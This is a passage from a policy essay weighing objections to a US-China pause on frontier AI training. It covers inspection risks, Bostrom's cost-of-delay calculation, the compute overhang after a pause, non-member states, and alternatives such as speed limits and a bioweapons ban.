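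The objection is therefore strongest against an agreement that makes America lose its lead, and it holds only if the race is fairly safe for the winner. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) questions whether winning is that safe. He agrees that America can't just stop while China continues. But he asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and every other source of national strength. This is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, which depends on AI being that powerful.

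Bauschard also worries that a large American lead would make China think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were close to general AI. Anthropic expects an overwhelming advantage to deter aggression. Both could be right, since China may be provoked when America is about to gain such a lead, but deterred once America has it. The risk of such a war makes R worth less, and hawks often leave out that risk when they describe the prize for winning.

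Anthropic's paper also gives two reasons to doubt that a pause would give up a victory. It says the competition has no finish line and is "an ongoing contest for advantage". It then says a close race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures. A large lead would relieve that pressure, but so would a limit that bound both countries.

### Inspection could give away secrets

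*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a more rigorous counterpart to Trump's remark that a leader should not open up. Building weapons is expensive, so rivals would often both gain by agreeing to build fewer, and a country can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. The paper argues that such agreements are still rare because inspectors who can tell whether a country is cheating may also learn how to attack the base they are visiting.

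In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country might arm and the other monitors it. If the monitor's chance of detecting arming in a given period is too low, the first country will cheat. But the closer the inspections, the more the monitor learns, and the more it could gain by using this knowledge in a war or an arms race. So the chance of detection has both a minimum and a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of inspection works, and the two countries end up in a costly conflict or arms race that both would rather avoid. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both countries can arm.

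Gan's model of an AI pause also has a lower and an upper limit on monitoring, but its upper limit comes from the cost of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman think the budget for inspectors is usually trivial compared with the cost of an arms race. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, the two countries would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Their historical cases make this more convincing. Iraq obstructed inspectors before the 2003 war although it no longer had the weapons they were looking for. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In the 1930s, Britain resisted inspection partly because the navy did not want other countries to see how low its stocks of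 war material had fallen.

The 1987 missile treaty shows how negotiators can verify compliance while limiting what inspectors learn. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided it could not accept them because Soviet inspectors would see American stealth technology and industrial processes. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type but revealed no details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides accepted that risk.

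Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that inspections pose a greater security risk when inspectors have to look closely and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. A data centre training a banned model looks much like one doing permitted work, and it may also hold the company's best models and methods. A Chinese inspector who learned an important training method could take home months of American progress without either country breaking the agreement.

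China would have its own reasons to object. Inspectors might find smuggled chips, or discover that China has fewer chips than its rivals believe. China would also give America a list of targets by declaring its sites under MIRI's draft treaty, which allows military strikes as a last resort.

Less intrusive checks could reduce the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that checks which protect confidential information may be especially feasible for large-scale AI. A device that reported only whether chips were training a model would serve the same purpose as the sensor in the missile treaty.

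Such devices are still prototypes, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely on simpler methods. Some of these, such as counting chips or confirming that a machine is switched off, reveal very little. Coe and Vaynman also suggest that a neutral agency could inspect both sides and report only whether each complied. Both countries would have to trust the agency, however, and the CIA's record in Iraq would not reassure China.

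This objection succeeds only if even the least intrusive inspections that could deter cheating would reveal something worth more to America than the agreement. That is plausible if inspectors would need to read research records, but much less plausible if they would only need to count chips.

### Delay costs lives

A joint pause would delay AI's benefits for everybody, even if China were America's closest ally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, now gives one of the strongest arguments against waiting too long. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

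His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If AI let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Launching it now then gives people more expected years than never launching it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent.

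The higher figure is not much use for judging a pause. It is based on comparing launching now with never launching, and on counting a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once, and his later models account for this reluctance.

A more useful question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. If we count only people alive today, a pause is worthwhile when the share who survive it, multiplied by their chance of surviving a later launch, is higher than their chance of surviving a launch now. Bostrom's models give everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, to match the 40 years that the average person has left. But 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. This lower rate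 is more realistic for a short pause, because most people alive today are not close to death.

For both rates, the table shows how far safety work would have to reduce the risk for the pause to be worthwhile, assuming a launch now would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone.

| Length of pause | If 1 in 40 people die each year | At today's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Below 18 percent | Below 19 percent |
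| 5 years | Below 9 percent | Below 17 percent |
| 10 years | Not worthwhile even at zero | Below 14 percent |

The last column makes long pauses look slightly better than they are, since the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged. Even so, a five-year pause like the one in Plan A would not need to reduce the risk very much to be worthwhile. The objection is far stronger if the initial risk is small. If it is 1 percent, no pause longer than about 16 months would be worthwhile at today's death rate, even if the pause eliminated the risk.

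In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly until superintelligence is ready to deploy and then pause for some months or a few years, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the real system. This is an argument about when to pause, and it supports something closer to Plan A, which lets AI reach the level of top human experts first, than to an immediate halt.

He also considers only people who are already alive. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss than a delay, and in earlier work he argued that even very long delays could then be worthwhile. In an online discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic complains that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the calculation was meant as one part of a fuller view. The paper says that it doesn't by itself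 support any particular policy, so a hawk can't rely on the 97 percent figure alone to argue against a treaty.

Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that superintelligence could reduce threats such as engineered diseases, so delaying it would tend to lower the total risk to humanity only if the risk from AI is high compared with other risks. Alexander supports a pause but takes this objection seriously. In 2023 he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that AI had about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world, but that without AI there was a greater than 50 percent chance of extinction or severe decline within a century. Spread evenly, 50 percent over a century is about 0.7 percent a year, so a five-year pause would add around 3 percent to the risk. He expects those dangers to take generations to build up, in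 which case a short pause would add less risk than that.

The lost wealth is harder to quantify. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general dilemma: governments want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman give an example from between the world wars. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, to make limits on their armies easier to check, but the damage to their economies might have outweighed the benefits. A ban on all large training runs would also be easy to check but expensive, though companies could still sell the models they already had.

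### A sudden jump after the pause

A pause in training doesn't stop people from making more and better chips. When the pause ends, companies can start using several years' worth of new chips at once, a backlog known as an overhang. If computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's example, there would be about 1,000 times as much after a five-year pause. Better training methods would add to the overhang unless the agreement also limited research.

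After a pause, AI might improve as much in a few months as it otherwise would have in several years. As Astral Codex Ten explains, gradual progress lets people find and fix problems in fairly simple systems before they build stronger ones. A pause that replaces gradual progress with sudden progress could therefore make AI more dangerous. A mutual pause would add another problem, because two rivals would restart on the same day, each with stockpiled chips and a reason to hurry.

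The best answer is to plan the restart before the pause begins. Negotiators could cap the number of new chips, as MIRI's draft allows, then raise the limit on training in steps. If the largest permitted training run doubled every three months, clearing a 1,000-fold backlog would take two and a half years. Inspectors would have to stay throughout, and both governments would have to resist companies that wanted to use their idle chips sooner.

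The objection is much stronger against an agreement that ends on a fixed date with no such plan, or one that collapses. If either country withdrew after four years, both would resume racing with far more computing power than before, and nobody would follow the schedule. A failed pause could therefore leave America in a worse race than before, even if China had not narrowed America's lead.

### Countries and groups outside the agreement

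An agreement between the United States and China would leave out about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed out that banning AI in the United States isn't enough if somebody can train it in Switzerland. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive AI development underground, or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative governments.

The European Union has about a fifteenth of America's computing capacity. As a rough rule, each halving of capacity adds a little over three months of delay, so a European project that used all of the EU's capacity would be about a year behind. No such project exists, and Europeans would also lose the benefit of learning from new American models. *America First*, an essay on pacing American companies, suggests that slowing them would probably also slow freely downloadable models from the rest of the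 world, though its author calls this speculation.

The two governments could also refuse to sell chips to countries that did not join. This would work for a while, since American companies and their suppliers in allied countries make most of the advanced ones. But non-members would eventually make their own, and better methods would let people do more with ordinary computers. In 2023 Alexander tried an online forecasting tool that predicted a singularity, or runaway AI progress, in 2040. Even with drastic limits on everyone's computing power, he could not get it to predict a date later than 2070.

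Enforcement would also become more intrusive as the hardware needed for frontier AI got cheaper. Bostrom lists a more totalitarian future among the possible harms of a pause. Alexander thinks it is silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because the usual problem with global treaties is that countries don't sign them or they don't work, and people who would accept a ban on frontier AI would not accept one that interfered with their laptops. If he is right, a very long pause would probably collapse before it became tyrannical, but that does little to support attempting one.

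Bostrom warns that if the agreement exempted national security work, AI development might move from companies to the armed forces, where it would be more secretive and more focused on destructive uses. Both governments could do this while complying with the agreement, so preventing it would require a narrow exemption or none.

Developers outside America and China would also keep going if the two countries raced, and they would have better models to copy. They are a reason to race only if one of them could reach a dangerous level of capability during a pause and America would then be less able to defend itself than if it had raced. This is unlikely in a pause of a year or two but quite likely in one of several decades, unless most other countries join.

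### Speed limits and narrow bans

These objections apply mostly to a halt. Amodei's list of possible agreements with China also includes a speed limit on self-improving AI and a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and each would avoid some of the objections.

| Objection | Halt where both stand | Speed limit | Ban on AI for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader gives up a victory | Victory comes later, gap preserved | Victory comes later, lead lasts longer | Does not apply |
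| Inspection reveals secrets | Less serious if chips are simply off | More serious | Less serious, as cheating gains little |
| Delay costs lives | Applies in full | Applies in part | Hardly applies |
| Sudden jump afterwards | Applies in full | Smaller jump | Does not apply |
| Others continue | Serious if the halt is long | Still applies | Applies in full |

A speed limit does less harm than a pause because progress continues. Halving the pace for two years delays AI's benefits by one year, and safety researchers keep getting stronger systems to study. But inspectors would have to judge how fast each country's AI was improving, which they can't do by counting chips. They might need to test unreleased models or read research plans, which a leading country most wants to keep secret.

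The ban on biological weapons avoids most of the objections because it requires so little. Neither government would gain much by secretly breaking it, so in Coe and Vaynman's model it would need less inspection. But the ban would not stop a terrorist group from using an AI model it had already downloaded, and it would not slow self-improving AI.

A hawk who objects mainly to the harm delay would do has reason to consider limiting the pace of AI development rather than halting it. One who objects mainly to inspection should find a complete halt easier to accept, because inspectors would learn few secrets from chips that are switched off.
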